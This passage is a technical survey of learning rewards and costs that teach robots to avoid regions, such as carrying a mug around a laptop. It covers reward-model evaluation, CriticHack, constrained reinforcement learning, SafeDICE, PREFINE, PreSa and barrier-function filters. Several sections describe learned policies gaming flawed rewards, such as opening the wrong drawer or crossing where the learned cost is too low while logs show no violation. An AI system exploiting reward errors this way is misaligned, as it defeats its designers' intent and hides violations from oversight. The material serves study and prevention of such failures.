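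Accuracy also ignores how far apart the scores are. Razin, Wang and colleagues prove in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) that even a perfectly accurate reward model can train a policy extremely slowly if it gives nearly equal scores to the outputs the policy currently produces. Their lower limit on training time doubles when the variance of those scores falls by a factor of eight. They confirmed the pattern in language models. A robot could also learn slowly from a reward model that scores the detour at 0.51 and the crossing at 0.50.

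The largest problem is that training moves the policy away from the data used to learn the reward, as in the causal-confusion experiments described earlier. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) reports the same drift in language models and finds that refitting the reward model on reweighted data during training improves the results.

Experiments differ on how well a reward model's accuracy predicts the quality of the resulting policy. Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, made ten reward models for language by flipping different shares of the training labels, treated each in turn as the truth, and trained policies on the others. Higher accuracy usually accompanied better policies (the rank correlation was 0.75 when the policy picked the best of several answers and 0.61 after reinforcement learning),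 but models of similar accuracy could produce quite different policies. In *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026), accuracy on a general benchmark poorly predicted which reward model would train the better language model.

The robot evidence is more favourable. Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues (*RoboReward*, 2026) took reward models from several stages of training, tested them on held-out episodes from three simulated arm tasks, and then trained policies with each model. The correlation between accuracy and policy performance was 0.83. However, the held-out episodes came from the same tasks as the training episodes, and the researchers measured only task success. Held-out accuracy may therefore be a fair guide to whether the robot will deliver the mug, but this result doesn't show that it predicts the route the robot will take.

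### Low error can still mean high regret

A team could measure the size of the model's errors instead of checking its rankings, but this has a similar limitation. *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* (Fluri, Lang and colleagues, 2025) shows that a low error on the training data doesn't guarantee that the trained policy will have low regret. Regret is the true reward the best policy would collect minus the true reward the trained policy collects.

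A small example shows when the two come apart. Suppose going around the laptop has a true reward of 0.8 and crossing it has a true reward of 0.1. The data contain 99 detours for every crossing. The model scores the detour correctly but gives the crossing 0.9. Its root mean squared error is

√(0.01 × 0.8²) = 0.08

which looks small on a scale from 0 to 1. A policy that maximises the learned reward will nevertheless cross every time, for a regret of 0.7.

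The mismatch occurs only when a bad trajectory is rare in the data and the policy can choose it. If half of the data were crossings, the same mistake would raise the error to 0.57, and the team would notice. Low error is reassuring when the data cover every available route well. If the two routes are equally common, an overall error of 0.08 means an error of at most 0.11 on either route, which is too small to reverse a true difference of 0.7.

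Tang, Chen and He (2026), in *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation*, give a general form of this argument. If J is a policy's average reward,

|J_learned − J_true| ≤ C × (root mean squared error on the training data)

where C measures how far the policy's behaviour has moved from the data. It is 1 when the policy behaves exactly as the data do. For the policy that always crosses, C is √(1/0.01) = 10, so the learned reward can overstate the true one by up to 0.8, which is exactly what happens in the example. If the data contain no crossings at all, C is infinite and the bound gives no limit.

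Tang and colleagues study language models, but this step of the proof would also hold for a robot's trajectories. It is more useful for explaining the failure than for predicting it, because calculating the error requires the true reward, which nobody can observe. A better learning algorithm cannot always avoid the problem either. *Pointwise or Pairwise* (2026) gives a lower bound showing that, for every algorithm, there is some true reward for which regret must grow with both the model's approximation error and the mismatch between policy and data.

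### Reward models compared with human rankings

The shortage of failures in robot datasets is a gap of this kind. Tian and colleagues measured its consequences with three reward models that score a robot video against a written instruction. ReWind is trained on successful recordings and on altered copies that stand in for failures. GVL prompts a general vision-language model, which takes images and text as input, to reason about progress frame by frame, and the researchers used GPT-5 as that model. Dopamine is a vision-language model further trained to predict progress.

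The human judgements were RoboArena's progress scores. For every pair of rollouts of the same task with different human scores, the researchers checked whether each model's total reward ranked them in the same order. Guessing would be right half the time. On picking and placing objects, the three models were right in 72% to 77% of pairs. On reorienting objects and pouring, accuracy fell to the low or mid 60s, and on tool use it was 52% to 62%.

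These figures cover everything the evaluators cared about, so they don't measure how often a model overlooked a violation. The earlier example of the lid hitting the bowl is more direct evidence, because all three models kept increasing their reward during the collision. However, it is a single case from the researchers' own hardware.

*Value-order correlation*, a common test, wouldn't have caught this. It measures whether the predicted reward rises over the course of a successful video, so a model that ignored the images and returned the elapsed time would get a perfect score.

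Tian and colleagues then gave GVL examples of failures in its prompt, without retraining it. Written descriptions of the failures made little difference. Adding videos of them improved accuracy by about 8% on simple tasks such as picking and pushing, where failures are easy to see, but didn't help with tool use. For the harder tasks, the examples also had to include a reward for each moment of the failed video. No human had supplied these rewards, so the researchers sampled ten sets from GVL and kept one that agreed with the human preference. This improved accuracy by about 10% even on tool use and pouring.

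The failure examples came from the same tasks used to test the model, so the gains may be smaller for a task with no recorded failures. For an avoid region, the result suggests marking the time steps when the mug was over the laptop, as well as keeping the video.

Tian and colleagues argue from these results for collecting and releasing data on bad behaviour at the scale of today's demonstration datasets, mainly by keeping the failures that already happen in testing and deployment. One objection is that vision-language models have already seen many accidents on the internet. Tian and colleagues reply that this footage rarely shows which robot behaviour a person would penalise. Written descriptions did not help GVL, which fits that reply. Another objection is that designers should write precise rules instead of learning a reward. Tian and colleagues consider the two complementary because rules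 are easier to check but hard to extend to every situation. A distance rule would work for a laptop if the robot knows where the laptop is and someone has chosen the distance.

### Making failures out of successes

Some teams create the missing failure examples themselves. Lee and colleagues pair existing videos with new instructions, so a recording of a robot putting a pepper in a pot becomes a failure when the instruction is to clean the pot. They also cut successful videos short so that the robot appears to have stopped partway. Their reward model, RoboReward, scores each video from 1 to 5.

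These manufactured failures reduced the smaller model's average error on the researchers' benchmark from 1.45 points to 0.85. But many of the benchmark's failures came from the same two procedures. On the RoboArena portion, which contains real failures, the manufactured ones made almost no difference (0.80 and 0.81).

The larger version had an average error of 0.67 and was good enough to train a real arm. The arm's success rate rose from 5% to 50% at moving a toy monkey and from 10% to 80% at opening a drawer. With rewards from a human, it reached 75% and 90%. Each success rate comes from 20 trials.

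RoboReward has a more basic limitation for avoidance because its scoring rules describe the final state. A 5 means that this state meets every requirement, so a mug that arrives safely after passing over the laptop can still score 5. Changing the instruction to "deliver the mug without passing over the laptop" would make such a video a failure, but the scoring rules would have to cover the whole motion, and the dataset would have to include some videos of the mug passing over the laptop.

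### How Robometer learns from comparisons

Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026), in *ROBOMETER*, use real failures without asking anyone to score them. Their model, Robometer, learns from more than a million recordings of 21 types of robot and of people. Its training loss has three parts:

L = L_pref + L_prog + L_succ

L_prog trains the model to predict progress at each frame, and L_succ trains it to predict whether the task is complete. For an expert recording with T frames, the progress target at frame t is t/T. A failed attempt has no such target, since the robot may get halfway and then drop a mug, for example. L_pref doesn't need one, because it trains the model to predict only which of two videos shows the task done better, using the same logarithmic loss as the Bradley–Terry model.

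The software builds these comparisons automatically. It pairs a successful attempt at a task with a failed or less complete one. It pairs videos of different tasks and marks the one that matches the instruction as better. It also plays part of a successful video backwards and marks the original as better, which teaches the model that progress can be undone.

The researchers removed parts of the training and tested the model on robots and scenes it hadn't seen. They scored its ranking of failed, partial and successful attempts with Kendall's tau, which is 1 if every pair is in the right order and about 0 for random guessing.

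| Training | Value-order correlation | Kendall's tau |
|---|---|---|
| Progress only | 0.93 | 0.31 |
| Progress and comparisons, without failed recordings | 0.95 | 0.54 |
| Progress and comparisons, with failed recordings | 0.94 | 0.64 |

Comparisons helped even without failures, and the failures helped further. The value-order correlation barely changed, which confirms how little it reveals about bad behaviour.

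None of these comparisons separates a clean delivery from one that crosses the laptop. If a dataset stores both as expert recordings, both have a final progress of 1, and the target keeps rising while the mug is over the laptop. A team could add pairs in which the clean delivery is the better one and use the same loss, but Liang and colleagues didn't test this.

On a real arm, training with Robometer raised success at a single-stage task from 20% to 85%, while training with RoboReward raised it to 55%. The researchers attribute the gap to RoboReward often giving its highest score when the robot had picked up the wrong object. Robometer had a similar weakness.

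### CriticHack: more successes and more wrong drawers

In *CRITICHACK*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained a simulated arm to open the middle drawer of a cabinet, using Robometer's prediction of success as the reward. An attempt counted as a success if the middle drawer ended at least 54 millimetres open. It counted as a wrong-drawer failure if the task failed and the arm opened the upper drawer, already ajar, more than 20 millimetres further. The simulator measured both outcomes, so the results didn't depend on Robometer's predictions. For comparison, the researchers trained other policies with the simulator's own measure of task completion as the reward.

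They then ran the policies on a real Franka arm without further training. The simulation results below are changes from the starting policy, which succeeded in 17.2% of attempts and opened the wrong drawer in 14.1%.

| Policy | Success, simulated | Wrong drawer, simulated | Success, real arm | Wrong drawer, real arm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 17.2% | 14.1% | 10.8% | 8.3% |
| Trained on Robometer | +10.2 points | +10.9 points | 17.5% | 24.2% |
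| Trained on true completion | +13.9 points | +1.6 points | 20.0% | 10.0% |

A team watching only the success rate would have thought the training was working. The simulated effect appeared in all five training runs, and RoboReward produced a similar one. The real-arm figures come from 120 trials for each row. On the real arm, training on Robometer led to 14.2 percentage points more wrong-drawer failures than training on true completion. The 95% interval runs from about 4 to 25 points, so it is clearer that failures increased than by how much.

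Testing Robometer in the usual way beforehand wouldn't have raised the alarm either. On the starting policy's attempts, the chance that it scored a random success above a random failure was 0.850, where 0.5 is guessing. For successes against wrong-drawer failures alone, it was 0.539. Of the 424 failures, 72 were wrong-drawer failures and 352 were others, mostly attempts that made little progress. Robometer separated successes from those others with a score of 0.914, and the overall figure is the weighted average:

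(72/424) × 0.539 + (352/424) × 0.914 = 0.850

This is the easy-pair problem again, with measured numbers.

### Why training increases both outcomes

Robometer didn't have to prefer the wrong drawer for training to make that failure more common. Suppose training maximises the learned reward minus T times a penalty for moving away from the starting policy. T is called the temperature, and a lower temperature lets the policy move further. In the best solution, the new probability of a trajectory ξ is

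P_new(ξ) ∝ P_old(ξ) × exp(R(ξ)/T)

The example below shows the effect when T is 0.5 and every attempt with the same outcome gets the same score. The starting shares are measured, but the scores are illustrative.

| Outcome | Share before | Score | exp(score/0.5) | Share after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right drawer | 17.2% | 0.60 | 3.32 | 31% |
| Wrong drawer | 14.1% | 0.55 | 3.00 | 23% |
| Other failure | 68.7% | 0.10 | 1.22 | 46% |

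The average score before training is about 0.25. Both drawer-opening outcomes score well above that, so both become more common and the other failures become less common. If the model had scored wrong-drawer attempts at 0.10 too, their share would have fallen to 11% and success would have risen to 36%. Under light training, an outcome becomes more common exactly when its average score exceeds that of the attempts it can replace.

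Robometer's real averages fit this pattern, at 0.64 for successes, 0.61 for wrong-drawer failures and 0.32 overall. The formula is only approximate for a large neural network, which can also learn behaviour that the starting policy never showed. Under strong training, the highest scores matter more than the averages. In two further runs where the policy concentrated on the top-scoring behaviour, wrong-drawer failures came to dominate and success fell.

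### A check before training, and a repair

The rule needs only the starting policy, so Luo and colleagues turned it into a check. They run the starting policy, label each attempt as a success, a wrong-object failure or another failure, and score every attempt with the reward model. If wrong-object failures score higher on average than the attempts they compete with, training will probably make these failures more common. Their checks used 120 to 512 attempts, few enough to label by hand, compared with 5,040 for one training run.

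The team has to work out which behaviors compete with each other. In a second task, the arm had to stack a red cube on a block and ignore a decoy. The starting policy chose a cube by its position, so it mainly stacked the decoy in place of the red cube, and the researchers needed to compare the averages for those two behaviors. Before training, they predicted a problem in one of three arrangements of the cubes. Wrong stacks rose from 20% to 69% in that arrangement and disappeared in the other two.

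The check predicted correctly in all nine studies that used it, and the researchers made seven of those predictions before training. This is strong evidence that the check works on two tasks, but the same team designed both the tasks and the check.

The repair removes the score that the robot earns by moving the wrong object. After each simulated attempt, the software returns every object that the instruction doesn't name to its starting position, renders the images again and passes the new images to Robometer. A wrongly opened upper drawer now appears untouched, so the attempt seems to have achieved little. Training on this reward increased success by 14.1 points and wrong-drawer failures by only 1.9 points. On the real arm, the resulting policies opened the wrong drawer in 10.8% of trials. Giving no reward whenever another drawer moved didn't work, because successful attempts also nudged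 the other drawers.

### What carries over to an avoid region

Luo and colleagues tested only errors about the goal, such as opening the wrong drawer, and not errors about the route, such as crossing the laptop. The reweighting rule doesn't depend on what an outcome is, so it should apply to crossings too, but nobody has shown that the check predicts them as well.

Suppose the starting policy delivers the mug by going around the laptop in 20% of attempts and across it in 15%, and fails to deliver it in 65%. A reward model that mainly rewards progress might score these outcomes at 0.70, 0.72 and 0.15. Crossings score well above the average of 0.35, so training at a temperature of 0.5 raises their share to 27%. If the team improves the model until crossings score 0.40, it ranks every detour above every crossing. But 0.40 is still above the new average of 0.30, so light training at the same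 temperature increases crossings slightly, to 16.5%. Only stronger training would start to reduce them. Crossings can therefore increase even when the model ranks the two routes correctly.

Crossings can also be harder to notice than wrong drawers, because a delivery that crosses the laptop still counts as a success. The closest evidence is in *CriticHack*, which separately counted every attempt that opened the upper drawer, including successful ones. That count rose by 15.7 points with Robometer and by 5.0 with true completion.

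The repair doesn't work for region avoidance because a mug can pass over a laptop without moving it, and putting the laptop back then changes nothing in the images. If the mug does knock the laptop aside, putting the laptop back removes the visible evidence of the collision and could raise the score.

Luo and colleagues gave Robometer eight frames from each attempt, which may also be too few to show a brief crossing. In a 20-second delivery, the frames would be almost 3 seconds apart, so a 1-second crossing would fall between them about two times in three.

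### Tests for a reward that should teach avoidance

Before training a policy, a team should add at least the following tests to the usual held-out accuracy.

1. Pairs near the boundary. The team builds pairs that differ only in distance, such as passes at 5 and 10 centimetres, 10 and 15, and 15 and 20, and reports accuracy separately for each. With 100 pairs in a group, a measured accuracy of 80% is uncertain by about 8 points either way. Distances and contacts should come from the robot's log or a simulator. *SafeStage* (2026), a benchmark of robot safety, compared automatic safety judgements with human ones on 240 rollouts and found close agreement, but notes that people may miss brief contacts and small clearance violations on video.

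2. Results by type of violation. Touching the laptop, passing above it and passing too close beside it need separate scores, because a common type can hide a rare one. For each type, the team calculates how often the model scores a clean success above a violation. *SafeManip* (2026) breaks down policies' violations by safety property in this way. *MANIGUARD* (2026) also reports how often a policy breaks a rule once it is in a situation where the rule applies. If only 30 of 100 rollouts go near the laptop and 6 of them cross it, the overall rate is 6%, but the rate among the relevant rollouts is 20%. For a learned cost, the team should also check the size of the predictions on the worst violations, which an ordinary fit tends to underestimate.

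3. Successful trajectories that intrude. *MANIGUARD* sorts rollouts into four groups, according to whether the task succeeded and whether the robot broke a rule. The team can do the same with the starting policy's rollouts and compare the learned reward's average for each group. Deliveries that cross the laptop should score below clean deliveries, and also below the average of whatever attempts they could replace. If the laptop is strictly forbidden, they should score below attempts that stay clear of it and never deliver the mug at all.

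## Training a policy that stays out of the region

A team with a tested reward or cost can use it to train a policy by reinforcement learning. It can also work without one, either by training a policy to copy the demonstrations or by adjusting a policy directly on labelled recordings. With any of these methods, it can add a program that checks every action before the robot carries it out. The methods need different data, and each can let the robot into the avoid region in a different way.

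### Copying the demonstrations

*Behaviour cloning* trains a policy to predict the demonstrator's action from each recorded state:

minimise −Σ log π(aₜ | sₜ)

Here π(aₜ | sₜ) is the policy's probability of taking the action the person took, and the sum is over all recorded steps. The method needs no reward, comparisons or simulator.

Its weakness is that the recordings cover only the states that demonstrators reached. A small error moves the arm off the demonstrated paths, where the policy has less training data, so the next error is likely to be larger. For example, suppose each step pushes the mug 1 millimetre towards the laptop. If the policy has learned from the recordings to remove 5% of the existing offset at every step, the mug is 1.7 centimetres off course after 40 steps. If the policy instead adds 5% to the offset because the position is unfamiliar, the mug is 12 centimetres off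 course. The second policy therefore enters the region even if the operator always stayed 10 centimetres away from it.

Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2011), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, describe how fast such errors can accumulate. If a policy errs with probability ε in states like those in the demonstrations, its total error over T steps can grow in proportion to εT² instead of εT, so a task twice as long can produce four times the error. To reduce this, they run the policy, have the expert supply the right action in the states it reaches, add those examples to the dataset, and retrain. The takeovers in the toilet-cleaning project served a similar purpose. Because this method lets an unfinished policy make mistakes near a laptop, the team should start in a simulator or with the foam block.

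Copying only safe recordings doesn't guarantee a safe policy. Verma, Kulur and colleagues (2026), in *PREFINE*, cloned 100 safe, high-reward trajectories for each of 12 simulated tasks, and the resulting policies exceeded the cost limit on six. On a walking task with a speed limit, the average cost was 3.21, where 1 is the limit. Gong, Varakantham and Kumar (2026), in *Offline Safe Policy Optimization From Heterogeneous Feedback*, also cloned safe trajectories for this task from the same public benchmark and got a cost of 0.04.

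The choice of recordings may explain part of this gap. Selecting for high reward favours walkers that move close to the speed limit, so a small error by the policy can push it over the limit. But the two teams also used different neural networks, and neither measured how errors accumulated.

### Telling a trained policy what to avoid

Vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and text into motion, also learn largely by copying demonstrations. The LIBERO-PeRM benchmark, released in October 2026, doesn't show whether they can already follow an instruction to avoid part of a table. It gives this instruction as an example, but Li and colleagues didn't include it among the eight motion preferences they tested. The closest one tells the robot to keep away from a wine bottle, a stove or another bowl, and the published scores pool it with the other seven.

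The score also depends on finishing the task:

satisfaction = average of (task success × d)

Task success is 1 or 0, and d is a grade of 0, ¼, ¾ or 1 for following the preference. A robot that keeps well away from the stove but drops the bowl scores 0. Without preference training, π0.5 scored 24.4%, a quarter of its 97.5% success rate, which is what it would score if every successful run received a grade of ¼. The other five models scored between 4% and 28%.

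Training on demonstrations that followed the preferences raised the score to 85.4%, but this policy had learned only from tasks with a preference. When Li and colleagues mixed in ordinary demonstrations, the score for motion preferences was 66.1%, and the policy completed 91% of tasks without a preference. Training on the ordinary demonstrations first and the preferences afterwards gave a similar motion score, 67.4%, but the completion rate for tasks without a preference fell to 52%.

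Spreading about 2,250 demonstrations over five layouts worked better than recording more in each of two. Adding recordings of the same layouts without a preference also helped, probably because the contrast shows which part of the motion is due to the instruction. A team teaching a robot to avoid a laptop could record both the detour and the direct route on the same desk, and label each with the instruction it follows.

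The policy performed badly when following the preference was incompatible with the task. It completed the task in 33% of runs, followed the preference in 29% and did neither in 38%. The benchmark doesn't test whether a robot can recognise such a conflict and ask what to do. All these results come from simulation.

### Setting a price on violations

Reinforcement learning can discover motions that nobody demonstrated, including ways to recover from errors. With a fixed penalty λ, the robot looks for the policy that maximises

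E(reward) − λ E(cost)

To enforce a cost limit d, the algorithm adjusts λ during training instead:

λ ← max(0, λ + η (C − d))

C is the average cost of the current policy, and η sets the size of each adjustment to λ. The variable λ is called a *Lagrange multiplier*. It rises while C is above the limit and falls while C is below it.

In the mug example, route A is 2 units shorter than route B and has a cost of 4, so crossing the laptop stops being worthwhile once λ exceeds 0.5. The table below uses a limit of 0.5 and an η of 0.08, and assumes the robot finds the best route in every round.

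| Round | λ | Best route | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | A | 4 |
| 2 | 0.28 | A | 4 |
| 3 | 0.56 | B | 0 |
| 4 | 0.52 | B | 0 |
| 5 | 0.48 | A | 4 |
| 6 to 12 | 0.76, falling to 0.52 | B | 0 |
| 13 | 0.48 | A | 4 |

From round 5, the pattern repeats every eight rounds, with one crossing and seven detours. The average cost is exactly 0.5, but a team that stops after round 13 has a policy that crosses the laptop every time. Real policies change more gradually, and smaller adjustments reduce the swings, but the team still has to measure the cost of the policy it intends to use.

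The multiplier adapts to the task, unlike a fixed penalty. At the second table described earlier, the robot still crosses the region with a penalty of 1, but a multiplier would keep rising past 2.67, where the 8-unit detour becomes worthwhile. The multiplier suits someone who wants violations limited however long the detour is. A fixed penalty is better for someone who would rather cross than go 8 units out of the way.

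The algorithm calculates C only from the learned cost. If labellers couldn't see the crossing and the learned cost of route A is 0.4 instead of 4, route A appears to be within the limit. The multiplier then stays at 0, and the robot crosses the laptop in every run while the training log shows no violation. An error in one place is enough to cause undetected crossings. If the learned cost is accurate on the left of the laptop but close to zero on the right, a larger penalty for violations pushes the robot towards the right. The ordinary fit tends to underestimate severe violations, which makes this kind of error more likely.

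Gong and colleagues tested the Constrained Decision Transformer, which generates actions to match a target reward and cost without using a multiplier, on 17 simulated tasks. Even with the true reward and cost, it stayed within the cost limit on only 7 tasks, and its average cost was 1.07. With a reward and cost learned from simulated feedback, it stayed within the limit on 5 tasks, its average cost rose to 1.51, and its average reward fell from 0.51 to 0.33.

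### Subtracting the violations with SafeDICE

Some methods skip the reward model and change the policy directly. They suit teams that have recordings but no simulator, because the robot doesn't have to try out violations during training.

Jang, Kim and colleagues, in *SafeDICE* (2023), start with a large collection of unlabelled recordings, some of which contain violations, and a small set of recordings known to contain them. They describe each set by how often the robot is in each state and takes each action there. If a share α of the unlabelled data comes from violating behaviour, then

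d_U = (1 − α) d_P + α d_N

where d_U, d_P and d_N are the frequencies in the unlabelled data, in acceptable behaviour and in violating behaviour. Rearranging gives the frequencies the robot should imitate:

d_P = (d_U − α d_N) / (1 − α)

α is unknown, so the algorithm estimates it as the smallest value of d_U / d_N across all states and actions. This assumes that violating behaviour includes something that acceptable behaviour almost never does, such as moving over the laptop.

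| Position of the mug | Unlabelled recordings | Known violations | Recovered behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beside the laptop, going around | 35% | 0% | 50% |
| Over the laptop | 15% | 50% | 0% |
| Elsewhere | 50% | 50% | 50% |

The smallest ratio is 15/50, so α is 0.3, and subtracting that share of the violations removes all the crossings. In practice, a neural network estimates the ratios. If it mistakenly gives even one state a ratio of 0.1, α drops to 0.1 and the recovered behaviour still spends 11% of its time over the laptop.

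After estimating α, the algorithm calculates a weight for every recorded action, taking into account which behaviour the robot's dynamics allow. It then trains the policy by behaviour cloning on the unlabelled recordings, using these weights so actions typical of violations have little influence on it.

Jang and colleagues tested the method on five simulated tasks, including two in which a robot had to reach goals or press buttons while avoiding hazards. On every task, the method had a lower average cost than four other methods, and a smaller share of its runs broke the limit. It also had the lowest cost in the worst 10% of runs on every task except balancing a pole on a cart, where some random starting positions made a violation unavoidable.

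On a walking task, the researchers also reduced the number of labelled violations from 50 to 5. They report that the method's lead over the others generally widened, although one competitor was largely unaffected and performed worse throughout. A method that works with few labelled violations is useful for an avoid region, where violations are difficult to record. However, trained policies produced all the recordings, and the labels depended on which policy produced each one. People's recordings would not separate as cleanly by operator, since careful operators sometimes enter the region briefly and careless ones often go around it.

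### Adjusting an existing policy with PREFINE

A team may already have a policy that does the task well but breaks the limit. Verma and colleagues adjust such a policy using 100 safe trajectories and 20 unsafe ones. Their method adapts Direct Preference Optimization, a technique for training language models on pairs of preferred and rejected answers.

A robot rarely visits exactly the same state in a safe recording and an unsafe one, so the algorithm creates the missing half of each pair. At each state in a safe recording, it treats the recorded action as the better one, a⁺, and samples an alternative from the current policy as the worse one, a⁻. In an unsafe recording, the recorded action is a⁻ and the sampled one is a⁺. The loss for each pair is

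−log σ(β [log(π(a⁺|s) / π_ref(a⁺|s)) − log(π(a⁻|s) / π_ref(a⁻|s))])

where π_ref is the original policy, σ is the function used earlier for safety labels, and β controls how strongly the algorithm reacts to a pair. The loss falls when the new policy makes a⁺ more likely and a⁻ less likely than the original did. For safe recordings, the algorithm adds a behaviour-cloning term, which keeps the policy close to motions that complete the task.

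Many of these pairs are wrong. If the mug is over the laptop for 4 steps of a 200-step recording, the algorithm treats all 200 actions as bad, including early ones unrelated to the crossing. Safe recordings that pass through the same states counteract this. The sampled action may also be no better or worse than the recorded one. The researchers found contradictory labels in about 54% of comparisons early in training on a walking task and in 38% later. On a running task, the share fell only from about 70% to 62%.

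The method nevertheless reduced violations on all 12 simulated tasks and brought 11 of them within the limit. Average cost fell from 5.65 to 0.36. Verma and colleagues describe the policies as retaining expert-level performance, but average reward fell by about a quarter, from 0.87 to 0.65. The loss varied widely, with a four-legged robot keeping all of its reward and a rolling ball that had to stay within boundaries losing more than half. Without the cloning term, cost fell further but task performance dropped sharply.

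Training took about 1.5 hours on a task where two competing methods took more than 10. The safe and unsafe sets came from the simulator's exact costs, so the results don't show how well the method would work if a labeller missed a violation.

### Combining preferences and safety labels with PreSa

PreSa, the method Gong and colleagues propose, uses the two kinds of answer recommended earlier for labellers, a preference about how well the robot does the task and a separate safety label. It gives each recorded segment ξ a score based on how much more likely its actions have become under the new policy:

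S(ξ) = Σ γᵗ log(π(aₜ|sₜ) / π_ref(aₜ|sₜ))

Both kinds of answer depend on this score:

P(ξ₁ ≻ ξ₂) = σ(α S(ξ₁) − α S(ξ₂))

P(ξ is safe) = σ(β S(ξ) − z)

Here α and β are scaling factors, and z is the average of βS over the recordings. The preference formula assumes that people judge a segment by its regret (the quality of its decisions) rather than by the reward it contains. Training looks for the policy that best explains the preferences among those that give the correct safety label an average probability of at least δ. A multiplier enforces this minimum.

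With β = 1 and z = 0, a δ of 0.95 would require a typical safe segment to become 19 times as likely as under the original policy, and a typical unsafe segment one-nineteenth as likely. This condition applies to the recordings, whereas an ordinary cost limit applies to what the robot does. If no recording crosses the right side of the laptop, a policy that crosses it can still satisfy the condition.

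Gong and colleagues prove that, with enough data, the average probability of a correct label will be about the same on the recordings as on new segments from the same source. The proof doesn't support their conclusion that a policy that looks safe on the data will remain safe in use, because a trained robot's segments come from its own behaviour, not from the source of the recordings.

They tested PreSa with 10,000 simulated comparisons per task. The table averages the 17 tasks for which they list results. The cost limit is 1.

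| Training method | Reward | Cost | Tasks within the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloning whole safe trajectories, chosen by true cost | 0.29 | 0.78 | 13 |
| Cloning segments labelled safe | 0.27 | 1.30 | 7 |
| Constrained Decision Transformer with learned reward and cost | 0.33 | 1.51 | 5 |
| PreSa | 0.24 | 0.67 | 14 |

PreSa was the safest of the four, but it earned the least reward. Cloning whole safe trajectories came close on both measures, so a team that can reliably identify safe recordings should try that simpler method first. PreSa had a larger advantage over cloning segments labelled safe, which is the fairer comparison because both use the same safety labels.

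The setting δ is also hard to translate into a limit on violations. On a task in which a drone flew in circles, raising δ from 0.55 to 0.95 reduced the cost from 2.21 to 0.72, but at 0.85, which sounds strict, the cost was still 1.13. A team would have to measure violations at several settings to find one that meets its limit.

Gong and colleagues also collected feedback from people on simulated cars crossing an intersection and making a U-turn. Human evaluators who didn't know which method had produced each run judged 85% of PreSa's runs safe, compared with 77% for a policy trained on one overall preference and 63% for the Constrained Decision Transformer with learned scores. This supports asking about safety separately, but with ten runs from each of three trained policies, the 8-point advantage over the single preference is only two or three runs per task.

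### Overriding actions at run time

A run-time filter can be added to a policy trained in any of these ways. One common kind uses a *control barrier function*, h, which is positive outside the avoid region, zero at its edge and negative inside. The filter permits an action only if

dh/dt ≥ −κh

where dh/dt is the rate at which h changes and κ sets how quickly the robot may approach the edge. Among the permitted actions, the filter chooses the one closest to the policy's own. If h is the distance to the region and κ is 1 per second, the mug can approach at up to 20 centimetres per second from 20 centimetres away, but only at 5 centimetres per second from 5 centimetres away.

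The function also has to reflect what the robot can do. With κ = 5, an arm moving at 50 centimetres per second doesn't have to slow down until it is 10 centimetres from the region. The arm described at the beginning needs 12.5 centimetres to stop from that speed, so it would enter. For a head-on approach, the designer can use

h = distance − v² / (2b)

where v is the speed and b is the strongest braking. This h reaches zero at the last point where the arm can still stop, which is the edge of the backward reachable tube.

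If the model of the robot, the sensors and h are all accurate, and a permitted action always exists, the filter keeps the robot out of the region. If h places the edge of the region 5 centimetres too close to the laptop, the filter will enforce that edge and let the robot come 5 centimetres too close. The filter can also leave the robot stuck. If the policy keeps pushing straight at the laptop, the robot will stop in front of it instead of going around.

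*Enhancing Safety in Learning from Demonstration Algorithms via Control Barrier Function Shielding* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) presents SECURE, a method that learns the barrier function h from end users and combines it with inverse reinforcement learning. The researchers report that it eliminated violations in their tests of a real arm cutting food with a knife. In a user study, people without robotics training used it to teach a robot to avoid a person and not spill coffee. The method is promising for regions that nobody has measured, but the demonstration errors described earlier can then affect the learned edge.

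In *Safety-Aware Preference-Based Learning for Safety-Critical Control* (2022), Cosner, Tucker and colleagues use preferences only to set how cautious the robot is. Engineers define the barrier, and a person compares the robot's behaviour under different filter settings. The researchers tested this on a four-legged robot in simulation and on hardware. A mistaken preference is less dangerous here than when preferences determine the region itself.

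Some regions are easier to recognise in an image than to describe by distance. Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy, in *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis* (2025), train a world model, a network that compresses camera images into a list of numbers z and predicts how an action will change them. A classifier ℓ(z), trained on labelled examples, is negative for failures. The algorithm then calculates

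V(z) = min(ℓ(z), maxₐ V(f(z, a)))

where f(z, a) is the predicted result of action a. V(z) is the lowest value of ℓ that the robot will encounter if it acts as safely as it can from now on. A negative value means that the model predicts a failure whatever the robot does, so the filter has to take over before V reaches zero. The researchers used this to keep a real Franka arm from spilling the contents of a bag, with both a trained policy and a human operator in control.

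The world model can be wrong about scenes unlike its training data, and may predict that a dangerous action is harmless. *Uncertainty-Aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025) treats states where the model is too uncertain as failures, so the robot avoids unfamiliar places as well as forbidden ones. *AnySafe* (Agrawal, Seo and colleagues, 2025) lets the user provide an image at run time of what to avoid, so the same filter can serve different users.

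Filters can also bring back the problem with behaviour cloning, because an override may move the arm to a position that no demonstrator visited, where the policy may choose a worse action than the one the filter blocked. The team should therefore test the policy and filter together and include the overridden states in further training.

### Choosing a route

The choice depends on what "avoid" means, how much error is tolerable and which data the team can get.

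| Region and tolerable error | Data and tools available | Route | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar scenes, where a brief entry does little harm | Careful demonstrations, including corrections | Behaviour cloning | Small errors carry the robot to states nobody demonstrated |
| Crossing is acceptable for a large enough gain | Comparisons that set avoidance against the task, and a simulator | Reinforcement learning with a penalty | The penalty is too small for longer detours |
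| Violations must stay within an average budget | Comparisons, safety labels and a simulator | Reinforcement learning with a cost limit | The robot exploits places where the learned cost is too low |
| Fewer violations than in the existing recordings | Many unlabelled recordings and a few known violations | SafeDICE | A wrong estimate of α leaves violations in |
| An existing policy must violate less, and some loss of performance is acceptable | Safe and unsafe recordings | PREFINE | Harmless actions count as violations, and task reward falls |
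| Fewer violations, with task quality judged separately | Recordings with task preferences and safety labels | PreSa | The policy fits the labels but violates in new states |
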